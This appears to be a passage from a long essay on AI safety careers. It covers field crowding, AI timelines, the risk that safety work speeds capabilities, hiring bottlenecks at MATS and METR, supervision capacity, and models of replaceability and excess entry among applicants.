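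AI systems have certainly changed faster than the number of people studying their safety, but on a logarithmic curve, a harder problem doesn't make a newcomer more valuable. If the problem becomes ten times as hard, the same effort achieves less in total, but one more person still adds 0.072/N because the curve moves down without becoming steeper. AI safety can therefore become crowded even if the problem is growing faster than the workforce, although some people argue otherwise.

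When a problem changes in ways that make old work obsolete, new work becomes more valuable. Suppose half of what the field knows stops being relevant each year as new kinds of model appear. A field that has grown 40% a year to 1,100 people would then have about 1,100 worker-years of useful knowledge instead of 3,300, and another year of work would be worth three times as much. But that work would become obsolete just as quickly, with only an eighth of it still useful after three years. Faster change is therefore a reason to value work done shortly before the critical moment, but this is hard to act on because nobody knows when that moment will be.

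### Joining before an unknown deadline

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same Oxford institute, argued in 2014 that most direct research on AI risk should wait. He thought people are "nearsighted" about distant threats, so they may pick the wrong risk, approach it in the wrong way, or struggle with something later tools will make easy. Research done then might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Experts surveyed around that time gave a median date of about 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, so there seemed to be decades in which to recruit and train people and work out what to do. An hour spent building the movement might yield a hundred hours of work later.

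Some work has to start early because its stages must be done in order. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and when a research programme has many stages like this, hiring more people can't make up for a late start. Ord was less sure how much this mattered for AI, and noted that examples from business involved delays of only a couple of years.

Cotton-Barratt then gave Ord another reason to do direct research early. If AI arrives soon, people will have done little safety work by then, so each piece will count for more than if AI arrives late, when the total will be much larger. Early scenarios therefore deserve more attention than their probability alone would justify.

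Cotton-Barratt turned this into two models, comparing AI within 20 years with AI 20 to 70 years away, and asked colleagues for estimates. The median answers were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that work aimed at it would be 1.5 times as relevant, and that the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. The first model multiplies these three numbers to get 3.3, so effort on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as effort on the later one. The second model assumed that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today remains a 1% increase forever. In that model, effort on the later scenario was about 50% more valuable. The answers varied so much that replacing one colleague's estimates with another's could reverse either result.

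The argument still applies, though the dates have moved. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gave transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years and a median arrival date of 2038. Ord uses "transformative AI" to mean, roughly, systems that could take over the world if their aims were wrong and that double the pace of science. Ord also expects AI safety to be less neglected later, which increases the value of direct work now.

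In a simplified example, a field has done 5,800 worker-years of work and grows 21% a year, and AI has a 20% chance of arriving in five years and an 80% chance of arriving in twelve. The field will have done about 15,000 worker-years by the early date and 57,000 by the late one, so a year of work done now is worth 3.8 times as much if AI comes early. The early scenario therefore accounts for almost half of the expected value of that work, even though it has only a 20% chance of happening.

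This favours people who can do useful work immediately. Hazem's student, who graduates in 2029, would contribute nothing if AI arrived in 2028. Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts in its research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that early scenarios are more neglected, but points out that later ones leave time to train researchers and understand the problem better. It also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research became fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027, partly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. A person would therefore have to reduce the risk by 30–50% more in the early scenario to have more impact there. Forethought finds this plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers but not for funders, who would struggle to spend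 tens of billions of dollars well so quickly.

The case is less clear for students. Ord thinks that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time, after allowing for the chance that advanced AI arrives before then. Such options include doing a PhD, making a major career change and training promising students.

### When safety work does harm

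Everything so far assumes that more safety work makes AI safer. In the comments on Hazem's article, Michael Dickens called the possibility that safety work does harm the model's biggest omission. Dickens believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which then helped turn language models into popular products. Dickens also worried that work on today's models might draw people away from longer-term problems.

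Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk, thinks a person is almost guaranteed to have a sizable effect on AI, but that making the effect positive is difficult. He argues that even worthless research does harm by taking up other people's attention, and that researchers who exaggerate their results encourage false hope.

Hazem had not thought of this and proposed assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of the field cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected cut is then 0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 10% = 8%. This lowers the recomputed model's estimate by a fifth, from 1,650 lives to about 1,320. With a 30% chance of harm, the estimate falls by three-fifths, and with a 50% chance it falls to zero. Another commenter pointed to a model by the research group Rethink Priorities whose default settings include a 30% chance that a small AI safety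 project makes things worse if it has any effect.

The adjustment assumes that harmful work does as much damage as useful work does good. If the damage were three times as large, a 10% chance of harm would cut the estimate by 40%, and if it were nine times as large, the expected value would be zero. Dickens doubted that a better formula would help much. People considering a safety career should first be able to explain why past work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it.

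Defenders of safety research reply that one person can hardly affect the pace of an industry that spends so much on progress. A researcher who finds something dangerous can also decide not to publish it. Critics answer that safety researchers often work unusually close to the most advanced systems, so comparing them with the whole industry understates their influence.

Rough arithmetic helps show what the disagreement depends on. If AI arrives one day sooner, a safety field of 1,100 people loses 1,100 days of work, or three worker-years. A researcher who brought AI forward by a day would cancel three years of their own work. But a whole day is a lot for one person. Suppose that 10,000 people drive progress in AI and that its speed is proportional to their number. A safety researcher who contributed as much to that progress as one of them would bring AI forward by about 53 minutes for each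 year worked, and the safety field would lose 0.11 worker-years. That is much less than the year of work the researcher adds. The loss would equal the gain only if the researcher's work advanced AI capabilities about nine times as much as the average industry worker's. In a safety field of 2,500, four times as much would be enough, because more people would lose time.

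## Why do employers report a shortage when most applicants are turned away?

MATS offered places to fewer than 6% of applicants to its summer 2026 fellowship. That same summer, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, advertised salaries of up to $503,000 but could not find enough researchers. Both can be true because most applicants would need supervision from experienced people, whom employers lack. Many applicants suspect that employers are also too choosy, and they are probably partly right.

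### How long is the queue?

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate is based on everyone who submitted the first stage of an application. Among people who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%.

The table shows what happened to the summer 2026 applicants. Its numbers come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the programme's internal records.

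| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed an automated first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Mentors ranked 63 people who got no offer and went on a waiting list. Another 330 reached a work test or interview, but no mentor ranked them.

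The 5.7% figure for 2026 leaves out unfinished applications, so the 7% for summer 2025 is a closer comparison than the 4.3%. The difference between 4.3% and 5.7% therefore doesn't show that MATS became easier to get into. Even the comparison with 7% is rough, because MATS reorganised its selection process in between.

Acceptance rates also understate the odds for a person who keeps trying. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same five fellowships, each with 50 places. Every fellowship accepts 5%, but a quarter of the people get in somewhere. Many real applicants also try again the next year. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before.

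Other fellowships are at least as selective. A spring 2026 review of hiring in the field estimated that many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish a fellowship that year. That is more than the whole field employs by McAleese's definition. At the growth rates given earlier, the field creates only 230 to 440 new posts a year, in addition to existing posts that open up when people leave.

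Most fellows therefore can't be going straight into the jobs that McAleese counted. Yet MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and a tally covering several programmes found a similar share, though its author gave several reasons to distrust it. If 80% of the 2026 fellows did the same, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people and more than double within a year. No headcount suggests growth anywhere near that fast. This may partly be because some people complete two fellowships, some return to a degree, and others work in university groups or company teams that McAleese's list leaves out. The earlier alumni also competed with fewer people for jobs.

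Applications are growing faster than the field, but it is unclear by how much. Ryan Kidd of MATS estimates that applications grow 1.8-fold a year and the number of working researchers 1.25-fold. At those rates, applications per researcher double in about two years. MATS's own applications have grown more slowly, by about 37% a year. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, 1,454 for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026. If that growth were typical, applications per researcher would take almost eight years to double.

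Some applicants are no longer students. The share with a doctorate rose from 20% to 28% over the four rounds before summer 2026. The 2026 records lack an education level for about a quarter of applicants, so it's unclear whether the rise continued. But employers say they are short of people who can run a safety team, and a doctorate doesn't give someone that ability.

### What employers cannot find

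Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told Business Insider in summer 2026 that METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money to grow, but couldn't find the people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, puts METR's staff at 35. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limits which questions METR can study and would like the whole field to have ten times as many people.

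Every employer would like better candidates, so complaints of a shortage don't prove much. A high salary is better evidence. In September METR advertised a computer forensics post at $402,048 to $578,583, as Ottenheimer (2026) noted with some scorn in *METR DFIR Role*. Ottenheimer added that in the same week METR had disclosed the theft of an access key, which the thieves used to run up about $600,000 in computing charges over three weeks before anybody noticed.

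High pay can end one employer's shortage by worsening another's. METR's president, Chris Painter, says its pay is close to what AI companies offer, except that it can't offer shares. METR recently recruited Benton, an experienced researcher, from Anthropic's safety team. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explains the move by a wish for independent scrutiny of the companies. People disagree about how often such moves happen. Someone who hires for METR once said that only two or three of its staff had come from full-time technical safety jobs, and a critic replied that about half the names on the staff list had been around the field for four to eight years.

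METR's difficulty is common. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations mostly told him that they had plenty of talented junior candidates but too few senior researchers to supervise them. They therefore wanted recruits who could choose their own research questions and do useful work from the start. The interviews produced impressions rather than statistics, and few of them covered policy work. But MATS's main work is training junior researchers, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard they are to place.

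In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run leading organisations. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) reports that they struggled most to find chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Several said that one to three years of relevant experience, plus a short course or a fellowship, can be enough for posts outside technical research, which is much more encouraging than Teichman's report. Demand for seniority seems strongest in technical research. Other employers often want someone with an unusual combination of experience and knowledge, such as a person who has worked in a ministry and also understands how companies test models.

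The spring 2026 review found similar gaps in several kinds of work:

- Operations, where organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from other industries but want programme managers who already know AI safety. A vacancy for a head of operations can hold up the hiring of several researchers.
- Security, a skill required in nearly half of the AI company posts on the 80,000 Hours job board. Few programmes train people for it.
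- Grantmaking, which only a few dozen people in the world do full time for AI safety.
- Research management, which a person can do well without being an outstanding researcher.

Teichman heard a related complaint that many policy candidates are technically strong but don't know which government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how an official gets a proposal through. People learn most of this by working in government.

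A shortage of experienced policy staff doesn't make it easier for a beginner to start in policy. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 17 of the 445 people who chose its policy and strategy track, or 3.8%. The rate was 6.4% for empirical research and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. Applicants could choose more than one track, so some are counted in more than one rate, but none of these rates suggests that MATS struggled to fill places in the fields where employers are short of people.

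Training programmes were slow to respond to these gaps. In 2025 someone who had been through the system counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for people who didn't want to be researchers. Each of those three accepted at most 2% of applicants. More options have since appeared. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists three November additions: a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, a course in Washington for technical people moving into policy, and a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders.

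### How a few missing supervisors keep hundreds of people waiting

A field's absorption capacity is the number of new people its existing organisations can manage and put to good use. In technical research, it depends mostly on how much time supervisors have.

Suppose a senior researcher can spare ten hours a week for supervision. One applicant would need two of those hours, because they can plan their own experiments and usually notice when a result looks wrong. Another is just as clever but less experienced, and would need all ten. The researcher can take five people like the first or one like the second, so the second would have to produce five times as much to be an equally good use of the time, which hardly any beginner could do. The employer therefore waits for someone who can work independently, and the post may stay empty for months while hundreds of people apply.

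The same constraint limits the whole field. Imagine 200 senior researchers who each supervise three juniors, which makes 600 junior posts. Every year a fifth of the juniors finish their training, and a third of those become supervisors. The field gains 40 supervisors, who can take 120 more juniors. The juniors who finished also free up 120 posts when they move up or leave, so 240 beginners can start.

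If the number of applicants doubles from 2,400 to 4,800 and the field still hires 240, the share who get a post falls from one in ten to one in twenty. The extra applicants help only as far as employers can tell which applicants are better. By contrast, an experienced manager who arrives from a university or a bank opens three junior posts at once.

In this invented example, the field grows by 20% a year, and extra money alone wouldn't change that. Money would help if it reduced the load on supervisors, for example by paying for research managers, better training, or recruitment from outside. The real field shows the same pattern, since donations have lately grown much faster than headcount.

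MATS now turns away most people who apply to be mentors, which seems to contradict the claim that supervisors are scarce. It accepted all of them for summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, and MATS expected to take 80 fellows.

One reason is that MATS chooses mentors for the quality of their research, and not everyone who offers to supervise would do it well. Supervising a fellow is also a much smaller commitment than employing someone, because it lasts less than three months and MATS covers the costs, while an employer has to find useful work for a new recruit for years. Funders can therefore add fellowships faster than employers can add jobs. Each new fellowship lets in another applicant, but it also adds to the competition for jobs afterwards.

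Mentorship is still more intensive than in most workplaces. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. Many fellowships also leave places empty because they find too few applicants they consider good enough, so more money for stipends wouldn't necessarily bring in more people.

Scarce supervision also changes how employers choose, because a bad recruit uses up the time of the people who are hardest to replace. Employers therefore want strong evidence before they commit. The organisations Teichman spoke to gave most weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a researcher whose judgement they trusted, and less to publications and interviews. It is uncertain how well any of these predicts later performance. A fellowship gives people a chance to earn such a recommendation, which is one reason so many apply even when they already have the skills.

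A lack of supervisors doesn't explain every vacancy. Some large organisations told Teichman that they had enough supervisors but couldn't add staff because of internal headcount limits. AI companies also distinguish safety research from building safety measures into products. For the second kind of job, they mostly promote their own engineers, who already know the company's code. An outsider might wait a long time for such a job even if the company had plenty of supervisors.

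### Do employers really need more people?

A job-seeker who posts on the EA Forum as Nick asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (February 2026) how a problem could be neglected when every job seemed to attract hundreds of candidates with excellent credentials. Nick also asked why organisations weren't creating more jobs if they had money and the next five to ten years were critical. Nick thought career advice should say plainly that only a few people would get a job and that most would have to help in other ways, such as donating or volunteering.

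Conor Barnes replied that applicants with good credentials often don't fit the job, which may require a particular skill and a lot of background knowledge. A problem can also need more people than the organisations working on it can manage, and Barnes thought outsiders underestimate how hard it is to coordinate a growing team. He added that competition is especially fierce at effective altruist organisations, and that many useful jobs are elsewhere.

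Nick objected that an employer with 300 good applicants picks the one who will be useful soonest because it has plenty of choice. During the Covid pandemic, technology companies expanded quickly by hiring people who didn't quite fit and training them, which Nick took as an example of real urgency. He added that if management is the bottleneck, organisations should be spending their money on managers and training.

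The comparison with Covid is weaker than it looks, partly because many of the companies that expanded in the pandemic laid off thousands of people soon afterwards. Small organisations also risk more with each hire. When another participant cited Google's hiring in 2013 as a model, Ian Turner pointed out that Google then had almost 50,000 staff and could risk a bad hire. At METR, one bad hire would be 3% of the organisation. Nick's question about managers is harder to answer. One would expect a field that has money and knows it lacks supervisors to have spent much more on finding and training them than it seems to have. The new programmes for senior people are a start, but they appeared only after years of growth in programmes for juniors.

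Another complaint in Nick's discussion was about honesty. Ebenezer Dukakis compared the field to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after the first 50 customers. The advertisement was accurate about the tacos, but people who drove across town would still feel misled and might never come back. Dukakis thought the restaurant could keep advertising but should mention how many portions it had. A career-changer with small children and no elite degree similarly wanted to know, before spending scarce evenings on applications, whether organisations can fill their posts with graduates of top universities.

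Ula Zarosa, who has worked for several effective altruist charities, doubted that anyone could give such a warning without also scaring off the few people employers are looking for. This is a real problem, because the people most easily discouraged aren't necessarily the weakest candidates. But a more specific message would avoid much of the problem. Saying that the field needs "people who can supervise others or work without much supervision" is closer to the evidence than saying it needs "more people". It would put off fewer experienced managers and leave fewer beginners feeling cheated.

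Employers might also be overlooking experienced people who do apply. Alex Parry, drawing on conversations with mid-career professionals, argued in the same thread that organisations ask for experienced managers but give too much weight to experience within effective altruism. A candidate with two years in the movement can beat somebody who has held far more responsibility elsewhere.

Interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety support this. They averaged about 15 years of experience in fields such as law, government and technology. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. People on the hiring side described screening questions that tested whether candidates had been to the right events or knew the right vocabulary, and some admitted that they found credentials from outside the field hard to assess. One employer said that at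 least 20 people in each round looked qualified at once. An employer with 20 such candidates for one post has enough applicants but may lack a way to choose between them.

Employers also have grounds for reporting a shortage. One found that candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did well. Recruiters also meet candidates who have used a chatbot to match their CVs perfectly to the advertisement and can't talk about the experience listed. One person who has often hired for technical teams would rather teach a researcher to manage than teach a manager enough about AI to set priorities.

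That last argument is convincing for the head of a research team but much less so for a head of operations. Applying it to every senior post would reduce junior hiring. In the example with 200 supervisors, not hiring one outside manager avoids a possible bad hire but also closes three junior posts. The employer sees that risk directly, while the three people who might have filled those posts receive another rejection.

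### AI agents and the beginner's job

AI agents now do some of the work that junior researchers used to learn from. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

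A supervisor might give a new recruit a task of about two to four hours in the first week. Giving it to an agent gets an answer sooner and doesn't require the supervisor to plan anyone's career. But agents still fail at more than half of these tasks, and somebody has to notice the failures. The employers in Teichman's interviews thought experienced engineers were much better at this. They could see when an agent had designed a program badly and tell it what to change. Junior engineers often accepted the code, and the team later had to rewrite it.

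Deciding what to work on has proved harder to automate. METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check each answer, as in coding and mathematics. It may take years to learn whether a research direction was good, so developers have much less to train on.

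The advantage of AI agents over beginners is that they can save senior researchers' time, not that they are cheap. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, enough to cover the stipends of at least six MATS fellows at $320 to $384 each per working day. The time saved may be worth that price to an organisation that is short of supervisors rather than money.

Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years, and demand for judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to rise. In late 2025 most of them still wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda, but a majority of the technical organisations thought that people who can come up with entirely new approaches would become more valuable within two years. Teichman had not systematically checked the forecasts in a 2024 MATS report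 but thought they had pointed in the right direction. AI agents have improved a great deal since Teichman's interviews, so the change could come sooner than employers expected.

Agents could also raise absorption capacity, because a beginner with a good agent can get a broken experiment running, or have a paper explained, without interrupting anybody. If that cut the supervision a beginner needs from ten hours a week to five, the senior researcher in the earlier example could take two beginners instead of one. This would add capacity only if the two beginners could still do something that the agents couldn't. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

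The greater danger is that the field will have too few supervisors in the future. Today's senior researchers learned to judge experiments by running a lot of them, including many that a supervisor would now give to an AI agent. An employer who uses an agent instead of hiring a beginner saves time this year, but several years later the whole field has one fewer person who can run a team. That loss may never matter if advanced AI arrives within three years, but if it takes ten, employers who have stopped training beginners will compete even harder for the same few senior people.

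## If one person takes the post, what is lost by the person who does not?

Someone who accepts a job in AI safety usually takes it from somebody else, who would have done most of the same work. How much they add by accepting depends on how good the runner-up was and what the runner-up does next. On moderate assumptions about how much ability varies, a typical successful applicant in a crowded hiring round adds about a quarter of what they appear to. The share is larger if a few applicants are far better than the rest and employers can tell who they are.

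### From "almost zero" to an apology

Early advice from 80,000 Hours was pessimistic. *Just what is making a difference*, a post now marked as out of date, argued that jobs with an ethical reputation attract so many applicants that the next person would be nearly as good, and that for most people the difference made by taking such a job was therefore "almost zero". *The Road Less Travelled* (2012) concluded that readers should go against the crowd and look for work that nobody else would do.

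The same argument seemed to excuse harmful jobs. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, published a month later, considered someone who joins an investment bank and gives away half their pay. If this person turned the job down, another banker would take it, do about the same harm and donate very little. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) made replaceability one of four arguments for taking a high-paying job in order to donate.

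80,000 Hours withdrew much of this in 2015, in the article that contains the surgeon example. It said a worker might matter more than the simple argument implies, because the employer might find nobody else at the same salary, the best candidate might be much better than the second, and the second would be free to do good elsewhere. It admitted that it had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view and had been slow to correct it, and apologised to anyone this had put off joining a high-impact organisation, including 80,000 Hours itself.

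80,000 Hours did not give a new estimate when it retreated. It suggested asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. This is good advice, because employers differ a lot. Kuhn points out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms, such as the trading company Jane Street, hire everybody who is good enough. A new recruit there displaces nobody. The same is true of a safety organisation that leaves research posts open until it finds someone who can do the work.

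### Following the person who lost out

In the same year that the early posts appeared, Todd's thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) criticised the "Simple Analysis", which compares a worker only with their immediate replacement. But the replacement leaves another job empty, someone else fills that one, and so on down a chain.

Suppose Ada would do 10 units of good a year in a post and Ben, the runner-up, would do 8. The simple comparison credits Ada with 2. But if Ada takes the post, Ben goes to a university lab and does 7 units in a job where Carla would have done 6. Carla returns to an ordinary software company and does none. The total is 17 with Ada in the post and 14 without her, so she adds 3. Had the lab job otherwise stayed empty, the comparison would be 17 with her and 8 without, and she would add 9. (In either case, whatever Ada would have achieved elsewhere has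 to come off.)

Ada's acceptance may also do net harm if Ben gives up on safety and takes a job making AI more capable, though neither she nor the employer will find out. The runner-up's next step matters most when they care about the same things as the person hired. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* contrasts charity staff, whose runners-up probably have similar aims, with people earning to give, whose runners-up would probably donate much less.

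Effective Altruism Concepts notes that economists account for the whole chain of job changes at once by estimating an elasticity. If ten more people become willing to work in a field and employment there rises by three, each adds 0.3 of a worker on average, regardless of who takes which job. Hazem's guess that 30% of a student's work would not have happened anyway was in effect a guess at this number. It could be close to zero for a beginner in a field where supervisors can't take on more people, and above one for an experienced manager whose arrival lets an employer hire three juniors.

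### Sharing the credit

When an outcome depends on several people, their counterfactual impacts may not add up to the good they do together. Suppose a researcher and an engineer can together build a safety test worth 100 units, and neither can build anything alone. If either left, all 100 units would be lost, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100, and the two figures add up to twice what they achieved. The opposite happens when two equally good applicants compete for one post worth 100 units. If either withdrew, the other would do the work, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though whoever is hired will do 100 units of good.

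The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the total into shares that always add up to it. If people arrive one at a time, each person's share is the amount their arrival adds to the total, averaged over every possible order. The researcher adds nothing by arriving first and 100 by arriving second, so their share is 50, and the engineer gets the same. With the single post, whoever arrives first adds 100 and whoever arrives second adds nothing, so each applicant again gets 50.

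The Shapley value can mislead someone who has to make a choice, even if it seems a fair way to share praise. Suppose Ada could do 30 units of good elsewhere, while Ben, who is just as good at the job, has no other useful work available. Together they do 130 units if Ada leaves the post to Ben and only 100 if she takes it. Yet her Shapley value for the post is 50, more than the 30 she could do elsewhere, which seems to favour taking it. Counterfactual reasoning gives the right answer as long as Ada knows what Ben will do. But if both decline because each expects the other to accept, the post stays empty. Ada can avoid both mistakes by asking the employer whether it has a second candidate it would be happy to hire.

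### Alice's gamble

Most people face this question before they have an offer, when they can only choose whether to try. In *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, Dan MacKinlay (2025) modelled that choice for Alice, an imaginary senior software engineer in her mid-thirties. Alice gives about a tenth of her income to charity and has saved enough to spend six months looking for a job in AI safety. Searching would cost her $50,000 a year, so six months without success would cost $25,000. If she succeeds, the change will cost her $60,000 a year in lower pay and $18,000 in lost donations, a total of $78,000.

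Let *p* be the chance that a single application succeeds and *r* the number of applications she makes in a year. Let *B* be the yearly benefit of the new job over the old one, *c* the yearly cost of searching, and *δ* the rate at which she discounts the future. A benefit of *B* every year is worth *B/δ* in total. Searching brings offers at a rate of *rp* a year, so the expected gain per year of searching is *rpB/δ*. Alice breaks even when this equals *c*, which gives

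*p* = *cδ* / (*rB*).

Suppose she values the good she would do in the new job at $100,000 a year. After subtracting the $78,000 loss, *B* is $22,000. Suppose also that she applies for two jobs a month and discounts the future by a third a year, roughly equivalent to expecting the job to last three years. For the search to be worthwhile, she needs a 3.2% chance per application, which gives her a 32% chance of getting a job within six months. The gamble can therefore be worth taking even though it fails about two times in three, so a high failure rate among career changers doesn't prove they were badly advised.

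The result is very sensitive to Alice's estimates, because *B* is a small difference between two large numbers. If she values the good the new job does at $90,000 instead of $100,000, she needs a 50% chance of success over the six months, but at $200,000 she needs only 7%. Hardly anyone could say which of these dollar values is right for a year of safety research.

The formula doesn't include the size of Alice's savings. As long as she learns nothing from being turned down, nothing in the formula changes from month to month, so if one month of searching is worth its cost, the next is too. But MacKinlay warns that applications aren't independent, because someone who doesn't suit one job is less likely to suit a similar one. After six rejections from similar employers, Alice should rate her chances lower than she did at the start, and she may do best to stop before her savings run out.

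### How far ahead is the successful applicant?

In the second step, MacKinlay considers the whole field. He assumes that *N* people apply for a fixed number of posts, *K*, and that employers can judge every applicant's ability perfectly and hire the best *K*. Another applicant gives employers one more person to choose from, but also adds one to the number of people who apply without getting a post, because the number of posts is fixed.

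The benefit depends on how ability varies. Suppose it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that very good people are rare and extremely good people much rarer. People above any given cutoff then exceed it by 1 on average. If the best *K* of *N* people are hired, the cutoff is about ln(*N/K*), so the average hire is worth about 1 + ln(*N/K*).

With 50 posts and 1,000 applicants, the hiring cutoff is 3 units of work and the average hire does 4. If one of the 50 had not applied, employers would have hired the fifty-first-best applicant, who would do about 3 units, so the average hire adds only about 1.

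When a successful candidate withdraws, everyone below moves up a place and the first person turned away gets a job, so even the best candidate should be compared with that person. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) describes an organisation that was hiring ten people and found it hard to choose between them. In the article's simulations, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates was a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. Somebody who gets the last of ten places therefore adds almost nothing over the person who just missed it, while the best candidate may add a great deal.

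A heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few people are far better than everyone else, gives a different result. In a common version, the share of people above a given level is proportional to that level raised to the power −*α*, so a smaller *α* means a heavier tail. If *α* is greater than 1, the people above any level average *α*/(*α* − 1) times that level. The average hire's advantage over the first person turned away is then 1/*α* of the hire's own value. The table assumes 50 posts and gives both distributions a mean of 1.

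| Distribution of ability | Applicants | First person turned away | Average hire | Added by the average hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1,000 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Exponential | 4,000 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Heavy tail, *α* = 2 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Heavy tail, *α* = 2 | 4,000 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 4.5 |

With the heavy tail, successful applicants become harder to replace as more people apply. 80,000 Hours found something similar for a single vacancy. As the number of applicants grew, the gap between the top two shrank to about 0.3 standard deviations when ability followed a normal distribution, like height, but kept widening when ability followed a log-normal distribution, which is closer to the spread of incomes.

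The expected value of applying still falls as the number of applicants grows. With four times as many applicants, each has a quarter of the chance of getting in. In the heavy-tailed case, a success adds twice as much, so the expected value halves. In the exponential case, a success adds the same amount as before, so the expected value falls to a quarter.

Nobody knows which case AI safety resembles. 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* reports that many biomedical researchers thought the best in their field often produce far more than others, but this is an impression, not a measurement. Citation counts are very unequal, though 80,000 Hours suspects that they exaggerate differences in productivity. Knowing that performance is log-normal wouldn't settle the question either, because, as a commenter on *How much does performance differ between people*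 pointed out, a log-normal distribution with little variance is practically indistinguishable from a normal one. In the 2019 simulations, the gap between the top two applicants stayed constant at an intermediate spread, however many people applied.

Applicants for a job may also vary less in ability than the population they come from. People who would be very bad at the job rarely apply, and the most accomplished look for more senior jobs. For instance, the summer 2026 applicants to MATS probably included few people who couldn't program at all and few who already ran a laboratory.

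### Why too many people might apply

In the exponential case, if average ability is worth $100,000 a year, one more applicant adds an expected $100,000 × *K/N* a year. MacKinlay compares this gain with the donations that unsuccessful applicants stop making while they search. For someone like Alice, those donations come to $9,000 over six months, or $3,000 a year when spread over the three years a job is assumed to last. The best number of applicants is 33 per post, where the gain equals the cost.

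MacKinlay leaves out the wages that applicants lose, reasoning that these are a private matter and cost the field nothing. This seems to understate what society loses, because an engineer who stops work for six months also stops producing software that somebody wanted. If a failed attempt costs the full $25,000, the best number of applicants per post falls to 12.

How many people would apply depends on what they count as their own contribution. In the third step of the model, Alice accounts for the person she displaces. In the exponential case, she adds $100,000 a year on average if hired, however large the crowd, so she still needs a 32% chance of success, and people like her stop applying at about three per post. If she instead credits herself with everything she would do in the job, success looks more valuable as the crowd grows, because the average hire is better. People then keep applying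 until there are about 50 per post.

| Whose stopping point | Applicants per post |
|---|---|
| Applicants who count only what they add | 3 |
| Best number, if a failed attempt costs $25,000 | 12 |
| Best number, if it costs $9,000 in lost donations | 33 |
| Applicants who count all the good done in the job | 50 |

Economists call the problem in the last row excess entry. In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986), N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed that too many firms enter a market when starting up has a fixed cost, firms sell above the cost of production, and newcomers take customers from existing firms. Suppose a new bakery costs $50,000 a year to run and earns $100,000 before that cost, but $70,000 of those earnings used to go to the bakery across the road. The new owner gains $50,000, but the two bakeries together are $20,000 worse off. If prices stay the same, customers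 gain only a choice of bakery.

An applicant who counts the whole value of a job as their own contribution makes the same mistake as the baker who counts all his profits, because the person they displaced would have produced much of that value. Mankiw and Whinston also found an exception: when newcomers sell something different, customers gain more than they pay for, and the market can end up with too few firms. In AI safety, the exception would cover people who start an organisation or bring a skill that employers can't find, since they take little from anyone else.

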